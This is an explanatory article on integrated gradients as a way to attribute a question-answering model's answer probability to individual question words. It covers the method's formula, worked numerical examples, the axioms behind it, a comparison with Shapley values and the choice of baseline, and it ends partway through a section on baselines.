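# Integrated gradients for finding which question words drive a question-answering model's answer

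## Question-answering models and the problem of knowing which words they used

Integrated gradients is a method for dividing a neural network's output among its inputs. In a question-answering model, it gives each word of the question a number for how much that word contributed to the answer. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced the method for neural networks in general. *Did the Model Understand the Question?* (Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues, 2018) then used it on models that answer questions about images, tables and passages of text. These numbers are useful because a model can answer a question correctly even when most of the question's words make no difference to its output.

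### Four kinds of model

A question usually comes with an image, table or passage that contains the answer, called the context. How a model combines the question with its context depends on the form of the answer.

Early models for answering questions about images chose from a fixed list of answers. The network in Kazemi and Elqursh's *Show, Ask, Attend, and Answer* (2017) processes the question one word at a time, uses the result to weight different regions of the image, and then assigns a probability to each of the 3,000 most common answers in its training data. It outputs the most probable one, so it cannot give the right answer if that answer is not among the 3,000.

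Questions about tables often need some calculation. Neural Programmer, described in *Learning a Natural Language Interface with Neural Programmer* (2016), turns the question into a program of four steps, each pairing an operation with a column. One example from Mudrakarta and colleagues is "reset (score), reset (score), min (score), print (name)". The "reset" steps select every row, "min" keeps the row with the lowest score, and "print" outputs the name in that row. The model was trained on about 10,000 questions with only their final answers, not the correct programs, so a wrong program that gives the right answer counts as a success.

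A model that answers questions about a passage selects a span, a run of consecutive words in the passage. It typically gives each position one probability of being the start of the answer and another of being the end, then outputs the span with the most probable pair of start and end positions.

A language model, the kind of system behind current chatbots, writes its answer piece by piece. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next piece of text, given all the text so far (*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, 2026). The question, the context and any instructions form a single input. The answer may contain hundreds of pieces, each with its own probability, so a researcher who wants to explain the answer must first choose which number to use to represent it.

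### From words to numbers

A model given the question "How many Olympic medals did Sweden win after the war?" first splits it into tokens, which are whole words or parts of words. "Olympic" might become "Olymp" and "ic". The model then replaces each token with an embedding, a vector of numbers that represents the token and is learned during training. The embedding of "medals" might begin 0.21, −1.30, 0.08 and continue for hundreds of entries.

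The model outputs a probability for each possible answer. Given a table of skating results as context, it might assign 0.70 to "12" and 0.20 to "9". The target is the single output number that a researcher wants to explain, here 0.70.

The gradient measures how fast the target changes as one input number changes. If raising one entry in the embedding of "medals" by 0.01 moves the probability of "12" from 0.700 to 0.702, the gradient for that entry is about 0.2. Embeddings make this possible because they represent each word as a vector, which can be changed by a small amount even though the word itself can't.

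A gradient alone does not measure how much a word contributed. Sundararajan and colleagues start from the linear model, where the output is a sum of coefficients times input values, and practitioners routinely inspect those products. If the output is 3*a* + 2*b*, with *a* = 1 and *b* = 4, it is more sensitive to *a*, whose coefficient is larger, but *b* contributes 8 of the total of 11. In a deep network, the gradient corresponds to the coefficients. In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) use *sensitivity* for what the gradient measures and *saliency* for each input word's actual effect on the prediction.

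An attribution is a number of this latter sort, assigned to an input for its contribution to one output of the model. In the formal definition of Sundararajan and colleagues, a function *F* represents the network and turns *n* input numbers, *x* = (*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ), into an output between 0 and 1. The attribution of the prediction at *x*, relative to a baseline *x*′, is a vector

*A*_F(*x*, *x*′) = (*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ),

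where *a*ᵢ is the contribution of *x*ᵢ to *F*(*x*). The baseline is an uninformative input, such as an empty question. It enters the definition because people who blame an outcome on some cause are comparing what happened with what would have happened without that cause. For text, adding up the values for all the entries of a word's embedding gives one score per word. A score can be negative, in which case the word pushed the probability down. Integrated gradients is one way of computing such a vector, by averaging gradients on the way from the baseline to the real question.

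### Content words and function words

Content words (nouns, main verbs, adjectives and most adverbs) carry the subject matter of a sentence, while function words have a mainly grammatical role. The sample question has an equal number of each.

| Word | Class | Role |
|---|---|---|
| How | function | question word |
| many | function | quantifier |
| Olympic | content | adjective |
| medals | content | noun |
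| did | function | auxiliary verb |
| Sweden | content | noun (name) |
| win | content | main verb |
| after | function | preposition |
| the | function | article |
| war | content | noun |

One should expect a roughly even split, since function words make up about half of ordinary English text, even though there are only about 150 of them.

The function words in a question help show what type of answer it needs. "How many" indicates a number, and "what" at the start of a question usually rules out "yes" and "no". Hand-written rules for sorting questions by answer type have long used such cues; Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of an opening "when", which signals a date. So a high score for "how" or "many" is not by itself a sign of a problem. The concern is that a model might get the answer type from these two words and then pick a likely number without using "medals" or "Sweden".

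Prepositions raise a similar difficulty. Replacing "after" with "before" in the sample question would probably change the correct answer. Yet researchers often work with lists of stop words, very common words that they expect to be dispensable, and the standard lists include "after". Mudrakarta and colleagues drew up their own list for this reason, citing the question "who ranked right after turkey?" Their list leaves out "how", "many" and "what", but it includes some main verbs, such as "bring" and "draw", so results about stop words apply only approximately to function words.

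### Why a test score is not enough

Researchers usually measure a question-answering model by its accuracy, the share of questions in a test set that it answers correctly. Accuracy depends only on the answers, so if a shortcut produces correct answers on the test set, a model that takes it gets the same credit as one that uses the whole question.

Such test sets are common. In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) counted answers in a widely used collection of questions about images. "Tennis" was correct for 41% of the questions that began "What sport is", and "2" for 39% of those that began "How many". Always answering "yes" to questions that began "Do you see a" was correct 87% of the time, because people wrote the questions while looking at the image and seldom asked about things that were not there. A model could therefore score very well on those questions without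 ever using the noun after "Do you see a".

Testing on held-out data does not help if the training and test questions share the same skew. *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* (2017) blames this arrangement for models that answer "2" to "how many" questions whatever the object, and proposes new splits of the data in which the common answers to each type of question differ between training and test. Goyal and colleagues instead paired each question, where they could, with two similar images that call for different answers, so that no model could get both right from the question alone. A model then needs the image, but it does not necessarily need every word of the question, because the question is the same for both images.

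Newer tests have the same weakness. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct option in multiple-choice tests without seeing the question. It scored 83% on TruthfulQA v2, where guessing would give 50%. It scored 39% on MMLU, a broad test that draws on human examinations, where chance is 25%, and 41% on the harder MMLU-Pro, where chance is 10%. Models can also answer many questions without the context. *Watch Before You Answer* (2026) reports that Gemini-3.1-Pro answered between 58% and 63% of the questions correctly on three video benchmarks without the video.

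Chandak and colleagues acknowledge a limit of these experiments, which is that a model that could exploit a shortcut may not do so when it has the full question. Success without the question can also come from reasoning rather than a superficial trick. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) examines 12 models that write out their reasoning before answering, and finds that when given only the options, they sometimes recall relevant facts or eliminate options. Removing the question can show that a test does not require it, but finding out whether a particular model used a particular word requires a measurement on that model with the question in place.

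The most direct way to measure which words a model used is to delete some and see whether the answer changes. Agrawal, Batra and Parikh (2016), in *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models*, did this with models that answer questions about images. They cut questions short and also dropped all the words of one part of speech. But a question with missing words may be unlike anything in the training data. Bastings and Filippova point out that the answer's probability may then fall mainly because the input is unusual, rather than because the missing word was important.

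### Attention weights as a rival explanation

Many networks already compute numbers that look like word scores. Their attention components compute a weight for each input position, with the weights adding up to one, and use these weights to mix information from those positions. Obtaining the weights requires no extra computation, and for several years researchers displayed them as explanations.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this practice on text classifiers, question-answering models and models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. They argued that if attention weights showed which words mattered, the weights should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions. Neither expectation held up well. On four sets of questions, the average rank correlation between attention and a gradient-based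 measure was between 0.17 and 0.30, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They could also often find very different weights that barely changed the prediction. For one negative film review, the original weights emphasized "waste" and the substitute weights emphasized "was", but the model's output was 0.01 with both.

The main reply was Wiegreffe and Pinter's *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). They objected that the substitute weights were not learned with the rest of the model, as the original weights were, and that a second possible explanation does not refute the first. They also showed that weights from a trained model improved a much simpler classifier that processes each word separately, so the weights must carry some information about importance. But they found the argument from weak correlations convincing.

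There is good reason to expect attention to mislead, though the correlations do not prove that the gradients are right and attention wrong. Bastings and Filippova explain that by the time a network computes its attention weights, the vector at each position may already contain information from other words, so a large weight on one position need not mean that the word there played a large role. Jain and Wallace's figures fit this explanation, since the correlations on the same four sets of questions rose to between 0.48 and 0.84 in a simpler model that kept the words separate until the attention step.

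An even simpler objection to using attention weights is that some models don't assign them to the question words. The image model of Kazemi and Elqursh assigns them to regions of the image, and the question-answering models of Jain and Wallace assign them to the passage. Language models do compute attention over every word of the input, but they do so many times. Even the small LLaMA-3.2-1B has 16 layers with 32 sets of weights in each.

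Work on language models has not supported the idea that attention shows which words matter. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, compared four measures of token importance in models of seven to eight billion parameters by deleting the information from the tokens that each measure ranked high or low. Raw attention did worst. The first token often received a lot of attention but added very little to the result, and measures that also accounted for the vectors being mixed did better. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, raised the attention on function words and punctuation by 16–24%. Two of their four models behaved as before, and the other two showed no clear gain. This evidence is weaker because the models were small and Dangal and Shakya confirmed the increase in attention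 only over short distances.

### What the two founding papers set out to do

Sundararajan and colleagues wanted an attribution method that would work on any deep network, whether its inputs were pixels, words or the atoms of a molecule. They thought such methods were hard to judge by their results, because an attribution may look strange either when the method is at fault or when the model really is using a strange feature. Experiments that alter the input can also introduce artifacts. They therefore began with axioms, properties that any acceptable attribution method should have, and looked for a method that satisfied them. They hoped the attributions would help developers find faults in networks and show doctors, for instance, which part of a scan led to a diagnosis.

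Mudrakarta and colleagues had the narrower aim of finding which question words a trained question-answering model depends on. Nobody can check by hand whether hundreds of thousands of test questions represent the real task, but most people answer questions well enough to say which words in a given question ought to matter. The researchers planned to compute attributions, look for important words with low scores and trivial words with high ones, and then rewrite questions to exploit the mismatch. One target was overstability, where a model keeps the same answer when a change in the question's meaning requires a new one. The rewritten questions would also test the attributions. If changing a high-scoring word altered the answer and changing a low-scoring word did not, that would support the attributions.

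## How integrated gradients divides an answer's probability among the words

The obvious way to score a word is to multiply its input values by the gradient, as in a linear model. In a deep network this can fail completely. Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-input example,

*f*(*x*) = 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*),

where ReLU, a standard component of networks, outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The function rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 after that. Take a baseline of 0 and an input of 2. The whole increase must come from *x*, because there is no other input, but the gradient at 2 is zero and so is the resulting score. Probabilities flatten out in much the same way. When a model is almost certain of its answer, a small change to any one word barely moves the probability, and every gradient is close to zero.

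Attributions based on the gradient at the input can also add up to more than the actual change in the output. Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, consider a firm whose spending is the amount it buys times the price times the exchange rate. The amount goes from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises from 4 to 90. Multiplying each change by the gradient at the final values gives 18, 82.5 and 30, which add up to 130.5, although spending rose by only 86.

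Both errors come from using the gradient at a single point. Integrated gradients uses the gradient at every point on the path from the baseline to the input.

### The formula

For an input *x* and a baseline *x*′, the attribution of the *i*-th input number is

IGᵢ(*x*, *x*′) = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*x*ᵢ dα.

Here α is the fraction of the way from the baseline to the input, so *x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′) is the baseline when α = 0, the real input when α = 1, and a blend of the two in between. The expression after the integral sign is the gradient of the output with respect to *x*ᵢ at that point. Integrating over α from 0 to 1 gives the average gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The factor in front, *x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ, is the change in *x*ᵢ along that line.

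In the saturation example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second half. The average gradient is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so the attribution is 1, which equals the increase in the function.

A number that is the same in the baseline and the input doesn't change along the path between them, so its attribution is zero. To isolate the question, Mudrakarta and colleagues use a baseline with an empty question and the same image, table or passage. The context therefore gets an attribution of zero, and the question's words share the entire change in the answer's probability.

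### The calculation, step by step

Computers approximate the integral by a sum. For a question-answering model the procedure is as follows.

1. Choose the target, for example the probability of "12", the answer that the model gave to the question about Sweden's medals. The target stays the same throughout, even at blends where the model would prefer another answer.
2. Choose a baseline, and record the target's value there and at the real question.
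3. Pick a number of steps, *m*, and build *m* interpolated inputs. In the *k*-th of these, every entry of every embedding has moved *k*/*m* of the way from its baseline value to its real value.
4. Compute the gradient of the target at each interpolated input, and average the *m* gradients entry by entry.
5. Multiply each entry's average gradient by its real value minus its baseline value.
6. Add up the products over all the entries of a word's embedding. If the model splits the word into several tokens, add up the tokens' scores too.
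7. Check that the word scores add up to the target's value at the real question minus its value at the baseline. If they don't, increase *m* and repeat.

The procedure does not require changing or retraining the model. One forward and one backward pass give the gradients for all the entries at once, so the number of passes depends on *m*, not on the number of words. The interpolated inputs generally do not correspond to real words, a complication related to the choice of baseline and path.

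### A worked example with two words

Suppose that a model's probability for a numerical answer depends on just two words, "how" and "many", and that a single number records whether each is present (1) or absent (0). Write *h* for "how" and *m* for "many", and let

*F* = 0.1 + 0.2*h* + 0.6*hm*.

The answer's probability is 0.1 with neither "How" nor "many" in the question and 0.9 with both. Adding only "How" raises it by 0.2, and adding only "many" doesn't change it. The remaining 0.6 appears only when both words are present.

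The gradient with respect to *h* is 0.2 + 0.6*m*, and the gradient with respect to *m* is 0.6*h*. On the straight line from the empty question to the full one, *h* and *m* both equal α, so the gradients are 0.2 + 0.6α and 0.6α. Since α averages 0.5 along the line, the average gradients are 0.5 and 0.3. Each word's presence goes from 0 to 1, so these averages are also the attributions, 0.5 for "how" and 0.3 for "many". They add up to 0.8, the full rise in the answer's probability from 0.1 to 0.9. Each word gets half of the 0.6 that they produce jointly, and "how" also gets the 0.2 that it produces alone.

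A computer taking four steps would evaluate the gradients at these points:

| α | Output | Gradient for "how" | Gradient for "many" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.1875 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.5875 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Average | | 0.575 | 0.375 |

The two averages add up to 0.95 instead of 0.8, so the check in the last step of the procedure reveals the error. The sum is too large because each point is at the right-hand end of its quarter of the line, where that quarter's gradients are largest.

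Deleting words gives different numbers. Without "how" the output falls from 0.9 to 0.1, a drop of 0.8, and without "many" it falls to 0.3, a drop of 0.6. These drops add up to 1.4, more than the output loses when both words are deleted, because each deletion removes the whole of the joint 0.6. The attribution of 0.5 to "how" is therefore the part of the total assigned to that word, and does not predict the effect of deleting it.

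### How many steps are enough

With *n* right-hand steps, the total in this example is 0.6/*n* too high, so 15 steps bring it within 5% of the true value. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough for that accuracy in real networks. They used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system they describe as highly nonlinear.

Later work suggests that no fixed number of steps is always enough. In *The Impact of Integration Step on Integrated Gradients*, Makino, Asazuma and colleagues (2024) measured the gap between the attributions' total and its correct value in BERT and RoBERTa, two language models used to classify texts. For the large version of BERT on news articles, more than 60 of 100 examples came within 5% of the correct total by 100 steps, and 98 did so by 1,000. But the error sometimes jumped as the number of steps grew, and a few examples were off by more than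 700% even at 5,000 steps. Some of these percentages may be so large only because the correct total was small.

Makino and colleagues attribute the errors to the gradient being close to zero along most of the line and very large over a short stretch, whose position differed from text to text. Evenly spaced points can miss this stretch or give it too much weight. In one case, a sum with 270 steps missed a stretch that a sum with 870 steps included. They recommend setting the number of steps separately for each text, by doubling it until the error stabilizes.

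Recent work on larger language models has used many steps. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) tried nine step counts between 100 and 1,500 and chose 500 for Falcon, Llama and Mistral models but 1,000 for a Qwen model, whose scores converged more slowly. *XU-RS* (2026) used 512 points for each of 123 baselines and 2,048 for each of the other five, for a total of 73,216 gradient evaluations in the final estimate.

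Choosing the points more carefully helps if the gradient varies smoothly. In the "how many" example it changes linearly, so taking the middle of each quarter instead of the right-hand end gives exactly 0.5 and 0.3. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a network for graph data built entirely from polynomial operations, so that a standard rule for placing the points (Gauss–Legendre quadrature) gives the exact integral with 2^(*L*−1) points, where *L* is the number of nonlinear blocks. This exactness isn't guaranteed for ordinary language models, and when Makino and colleagues tried the same rule on BERT and RoBERTa, it did worse than the plain right-hand sum.

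A correct total doesn't guarantee correct scores for the individual words, since errors can cancel. Suppose the output were 0.5 + 0.4*h*² − 0.4*m*². The true attributions are 0.4 and −0.4, and four right-hand steps give 0.5 and −0.5. Both pairs add up to zero, so checking the total doesn't reveal the error. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) found a milder version of this in an image model, where it divided the output among 16,384 routes through the network. The total was within 1% of the correct value at the smallest number of steps tried. The list of the largest contributions needed more steps to settle, and by 64 steps it closely matched the 512-step list on the great majority of images. It is therefore sensible to also check that the word scores stop changing as the number of steps increases.

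### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues argued that integrated gradients satisfies their axioms and that the rival methods they examined violate at least one of them.

*Sensitivity* requires that if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and produce different outputs, that feature gets a non-zero attribution. (This is not the sensitivity that a gradient measures.) The plain gradient violates this axiom in the saturation example. *Dummy* requires that an input get zero attribution if the output never depends on it. Integrated gradients satisfies dummy because the gradient for such an input is zero everywhere on the line.

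*Implementation invariance* requires that two networks receive the same attributions if they give the same output for every input, even if their internal structure differs. Sundararajan and colleagues show two small networks that both compute ReLU(*x*₁ − 1 − *x*₂) for non-negative inputs. At *x*₁ = 3 and *x*₂ = 1, with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients attributes 1.5 to *x*₁ and −0.5 to *x*₂ in both networks. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, two older methods that pass the output back through the network layer by layer, give different attributions for the two networks.

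*Linearity* requires that if a system's output is a weighted average of two models' outputs, its attributions are the same weighted average of their attributions. *Symmetry* requires that two inputs get equal attributions if swapping them never changes the output and they have equal values in the actual input and equal values in the baseline.

The last step of the procedure checks *completeness*, the property that the attributions add up to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′). Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) point out in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that completeness also gives the scores their units. An attribution of 0.3 means that the word contributes 0.3 to the change in probability.

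To prove this, let *g*(α) be the output at the point a fraction α of the way along the line, so that *g*(0) = *F*(*x*′) and *g*(1) = *F*(*x*). By the chain rule, the rate at which *g* changes is the sum, over all the inputs, of each input's gradient times the difference *x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ. Integrating this rate from 0 to 1 gives *g*(1) − *g*(0), by the fundamental theorem of calculus. Integrating the sum one term at a time gives the attributions, so they add up to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′).

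The original version of this argument assumed only that *F* is continuous and has a gradient almost everywhere. In *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, Lerma and Lucas (2021) observe that this is too weak. For example, Cantor's staircase climbs continuously from 0 to 1, but its slope is zero almost everywhere, so integrating the slope gives 0 instead of 1. Lerma and Lucas repair the proof by adding two conditions. The function's steepness must have an upper limit, and the gradient must exist at almost every point of the line itself. Common networks meet the first condition. The second can fail in special cases, such as max(*x*₁, *x*₂) on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), where the two inputs are always equal and the gradient doesn't exist at any point.

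### Is it the only method that satisfies them?

The proof of completeness works for any smooth route from the baseline to the input, not just the straight line. Methods that use other routes are called path methods. The only difference from integrated gradients is that they multiply each input's gradient by the speed at which that input is moving at that point on the route, instead of by one fixed distance.

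The choice of route can change the division a great deal. In the "how many" example, a route that brings in all of "how" before any of "many" gives "how" 0.2 and "many" 0.6. The opposite order gives them 0.8 and 0, and the straight line gives them 0.5 and 0.3. All three divisions add up to 0.8.

Sundararajan and colleagues argued for the straight-line path in two stages, neither of which holds as they stated it. They first cited a theorem by the economist Eric Friedman to argue that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness together. They then offered a proof that integrated gradients is the only path method that also satisfies symmetry. They conceded that other methods are possible if attributions are averaged over several paths.

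Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, found the flaw in the first stage. Friedman's theorem is about sharing the cost of a project among its participants, where greater demand never lowers the cost and nobody pays a negative share. A network's output can fall as well as rise, so its attributions must be allowed to be negative, and this allows routes that double back. One such route adds "how", adds "many", removes "how", removes "many", and then adds "how" and "many" again. It gives attributions of −0.4 for "how" and 1.2 for "many". They add up to 0.8, and the method satisfies the other three axioms as well, but "how" gets a negative score even though adding it never lowers the output.

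Lundstrom and colleagues rule out such cases with an extra axiom, non-decreasing positivity: if moving any input from its baseline value towards its real value never lowers the output, no attribution may be negative. They prove that the methods satisfying completeness, linearity, dummy and this new axiom are averages over routes that never double back. The proof covers smooth functions and, under some conditions, networks with ReLUs. They also correct Sundararajan and colleagues' claim that completeness implies sensitivity. This is true only of some methods, including integrated gradients, which always gives zero to an input that doesn't differ from its baseline value.

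The second stage fails because symmetry applies only to inputs with equal values at both ends, and two words' embeddings will almost never have them. Lerma and Lucas constructed another rule that satisfies symmetry, which takes the straight line whenever two inputs are equal at both ends and a curve otherwise. They admit that this rule is artificial and see no reason to prefer it.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn close this gap with affine scale invariance, which requires that a change of units, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius, not change the attributions. We can always choose units in which every input that changes goes from 0 to 1. These inputs are then equal at both ends of the route, so symmetry requires them to move together, and the route is the diagonal. Changing back to the original units stretches the diagonal but leaves it straight. Integrated gradients is therefore the only method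 that satisfies both symmetry and affine scale invariance among those that follow a single route without doubling back.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also prove that other sets of axioms uniquely determine integrated gradients. One set includes proportionality, which says that if the output depends only on the sum of the inputs and the baseline is zero, the attributions must be proportional to the inputs. This is natural for investors who pay into a common fund. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that it looks less natural for machine learning, and it is hard to see why it should hold for the entries of an embedding. Another set includes an axiom that compares inputs. If one input's gradient is never larger than another's anywhere between the baseline and the input, its attribution per unit of distance must not be larger either. This is easier to accept because it only requires the attributions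 to follow the gradients.

It is debatable how much these theorems settle. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) proves that reasonable axioms allow only one formula for a given path, and concludes that the real question is which path to use. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) objects that every uniqueness result fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. This seems too strong about the path, because the results based on proportionality and on comparing gradients start from baseline methods in general and derive the straight line. But the user still has to choose the baseline and accept the axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn themselves doubt that any single method is best, noting that no cost-sharing method can have every desirable property.

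### Comparison with Shapley values

The best-known alternative is the Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory. The version closest to integrated gradients starts from the baseline and switches the inputs to their real values one at a time. An input's score is the change in the output when that input is switched, averaged over all possible orders.

*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) compares integrated gradients with the Shapley value geometrically. The baseline and the input are opposite corners of a cube with one dimension for each input feature. Integrated gradients follows the diagonal between them, while the Shapley value averages over the routes along the edges. If one splits each feature's change into many small steps and takes the steps in random order, the typical route stays close to the diagonal, and for a smooth function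 the resulting Shapley value approaches integrated gradients.

For "how many", the two orders give "how" 0.2 and 0.8, and "many" 0.6 and 0. The averages are 0.5 and 0.3, the same as with integrated gradients. The two methods agree here because of the function's form. Sun and Sundararajan prove that they always agree if the output is a sum of terms that each depend on a single input or are a product in which no input appears more than once. For any other function, they disagree somewhere. The output of a real network rarely has this form.

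Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate the difference with min(*x*₁, *x*₂), the smaller of two numbers, which rises from 0 at a baseline of zero to 1 at *x*₁ = 1 and *x*₂ = 3. On the straight line between these points, *x*₂ is always three times *x*₁, so *x*₁ is the smaller number. Only *x*₁ has a non-zero gradient, so integrated gradients gives it the full 1. In the Shapley calculation, switching the first input changes nothing and switching the second raises the output to 1. Each input gets one half because the calculation averages over both orders. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between the two results somewhat subjective.

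In this example, integrated gradients gives *x*₂ a score of zero, even though setting *x*₂ to zero would remove the entire output. Sensitivity guarantees a non-zero score only if a single input differs from the baseline, so Mudrakarta and colleagues' informal remark that influential variables always get some attribution is not true in general. A question word with a score near zero may still be necessary for the answer.

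In other cases, the division by integrated gradients looks more reasonable. For (*x*₁ + *x*₂)³ at *x*₁ = 5 and *x*₂ = 1, Sundararajan and Najmi calculate that integrated gradients gives attributions of 180 and 36, in proportion to the inputs, while the Shapley values are 170 and 46. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use the example *x*₁¹⁰⁰*x*₂ with a baseline of zero. The Shapley value splits the result equally, but integrated gradients gives *x*₁ a share of 100/101 because *x*₁ appears 100 times in the product and *x*₂ only once.

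Sundararajan and colleagues had two practical objections to the Shapley value. The first was the amount of computation it requires, which they illustrated with an image of 10,000 pixels. This matters much less for questions. A ten-word question has more than 3.6 million orderings but only 1,024 subsets of words, so the exact Shapley values take 1,024 runs of the model, about as many as integrated gradients may need for a difficult example. The second objection was that inputs with some features removed can be unlike anything in the model's training data. A question with half its words missing is odd, but integrated gradients also uses odd inputs, such as a question in which every embedding is halfway between a real word and a blank baseline.

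### Negative scores, and adding up a word's entries

A negative score means that a word lowered the target on balance, not that the model ignored or misread it. Suppose that "after" gets −0.1 when the target is the probability of "12". The model may have treated "after" as evidence for "9", and that could even be the correct reading, with the other words wrongly raising the probability of "12".

The meaning of a score's sign depends on which answer is the target. The probabilities of all possible answers add up to one, and the gradient of this constant sum is zero. Because integrated gradients is linear, a word's scores across all possible answers also add up to zero. A word that raises the probability of one answer lowers the combined probability of the others by the same amount, so nearly every word has negative scores for some answers.

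A word's embedding has hundreds of entries, whose attributions must be combined into a single score. Adding them with their signs preserves completeness, as Feng and colleagues note for the features of a node in a graph, because grouping the terms of a sum doesn't change the total. The alternative is to take a norm, usually the square root of the sum of the squared attributions. A norm is never negative, so it can't distinguish a word that supported the answer from one that opposed it. Norms also don't add up to the change in probability, so the scores can't be read as amounts of probability and their total can't be used to check the calculation.

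The two summaries can rank words in opposite orders. If one word's embedding has two entries with attributions of 0.3 and −0.3, its sum is 0 and its norm is about 0.42. Another word with 0.2 and 0.1 has a sum of 0.3 and a norm of about 0.22. One might defend the norm here because the first word's entries have larger attributions, which the sum hides by canceling them.

That defence is weak, because the size of the norm depends on an arbitrary choice of axes. Suppose the first word's two entries each move by 1, with average gradients of 0.3 and −0.3. The norm is then 0.42 and the signed sum is 0. We can rotate the axes of the embedding space by 45 degrees and adjust the network's first layer to undo the rotation, without changing any of the model's answers. The whole movement then lies along one new axis and the whole gradient along the other, so both products are zero and the norm falls to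 0. The signed sum stays at 0.

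## The empty question and the path from it to the real one

An attribution compares the real question with a baseline, so changing the baseline can change the score for "medals" even if the model and the question stay the same.

The usual baseline in question answering keeps the context and empties only the question. Mudrakarta and colleagues did this by replacing each question word's embedding with that of padding, the filler used to bring short texts up to a fixed length. Their scores therefore measure how much the question words add when the model already has the context. Emptying both would divide the credit differently. For example, if the output is 0.1 + 0.8*qc*, where *q* and *c* are 1 when the question and the context are present and 0 when they are empty, the question gets 0.8 with the context present throughout, but the question and the context get 0.4 each if both start out empty.

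### Ways to empty a question

Padding is one of at least five candidates for the embedding that replaces each word. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), a comparison of attribution methods for text classifiers, also lists the zero vector, the average embedding, the unknown-word embedding and the mask embedding.

*Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) argues for using padding because it appears in training regardless of the text or the correct output, so models learn to treat it as uninformative. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, argues against it because the padding embedding is untrained and could happen to lie close to that of a particular word. Which argument holds probably depends on the model. If a model's attention skips padding positions, it can't learn during training that padding is uninformative.

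The mask embedding comes from training BERT and similar models to predict random words hidden behind a mask token. Enguehard reasons that it should therefore be about equally close to every word. But a mask token indicates that a word is missing, not that there was never a word there, and the model has learned to fill the gap from the surrounding words. Many current language models have no mask token.

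The unknown-word embedding represents any word outside the model's vocabulary. Such words are often rare names, so it may not be neutral either. *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (2025) gives some indirect support for using the average embedding, which is the mean over the whole vocabulary. When zero vectors replaced some tokens during further training of a language model, the gradients often became infinite, and using the average embedding instead solved the problem. The experiment didn't test attributions, but it suggests that the zero vector can be an extreme input.

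### Do unimportant words have small embeddings?

Sundararajan and colleagues recommended the zero vector for text. They argued that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings with small norms (lengths), so a completely unimportant word would have a zero embedding. They conceded that the zero vector is not a valid input to a text model, unlike a black image for an image model.

The premise holds for some embeddings. *Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain* (Oyama, Yokoi and Shimodaira, 2022) studied embeddings that a simple network learned from 17 million words and measured how much seeing a word changes the probabilities of the words around it. "The", "in" and "and" scored 0.04, while the most informative words scored above 9. Among words that occurred more than 1,000 times, the squared norm accounted for 83% of the variation in this measure. *Static Word Embeddings for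 Sentence Semantic Representation* (2025) similarly finds that proper nouns have the largest average norm of any part of speech.

The pattern is weaker in BERT. *On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) reports an average norm of 0.95 for the 100 most frequent words and 1.45 for the rarest group measured, so even common words are not close to zero. BERT also rescales its vectors at every layer, and *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) suggests that this makes it hard for the norm to represent importance.

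Other evidence suggests the opposite. *On the Curious Case of ℓ₂ norm of Sense Embeddings* (2022) cites a theoretical result that, under certain assumptions, more frequent words have larger norms. *An Isotropy Analysis in the Multilingual BERT Embedding Space* (2021) finds rare words near zero and frequent words far from it, although it examines the vectors the model computes in context, not its input embeddings.

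Even where the premise holds, it doesn't lead to the zero vector. In the theory of Oyama and colleagues, a word's information depends on its distance from the frequency-weighted average embedding, so the point of no information is this average. They expect it to lie very close to words such as "a" and "the". A word can also be uninformative in general and still decide a particular question, as "after" does in the question about Sweden's medals. A small embedding doesn't force a low score on such a word, because a large gradient can make up for the short distance from the zero vector.

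There is little direct evidence on zero baselines in question answering. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) shows one question for which integrated gradients with a zero baseline highlighted no discernible pattern, and speculates that the baseline was the cause.

### How much the baseline matters

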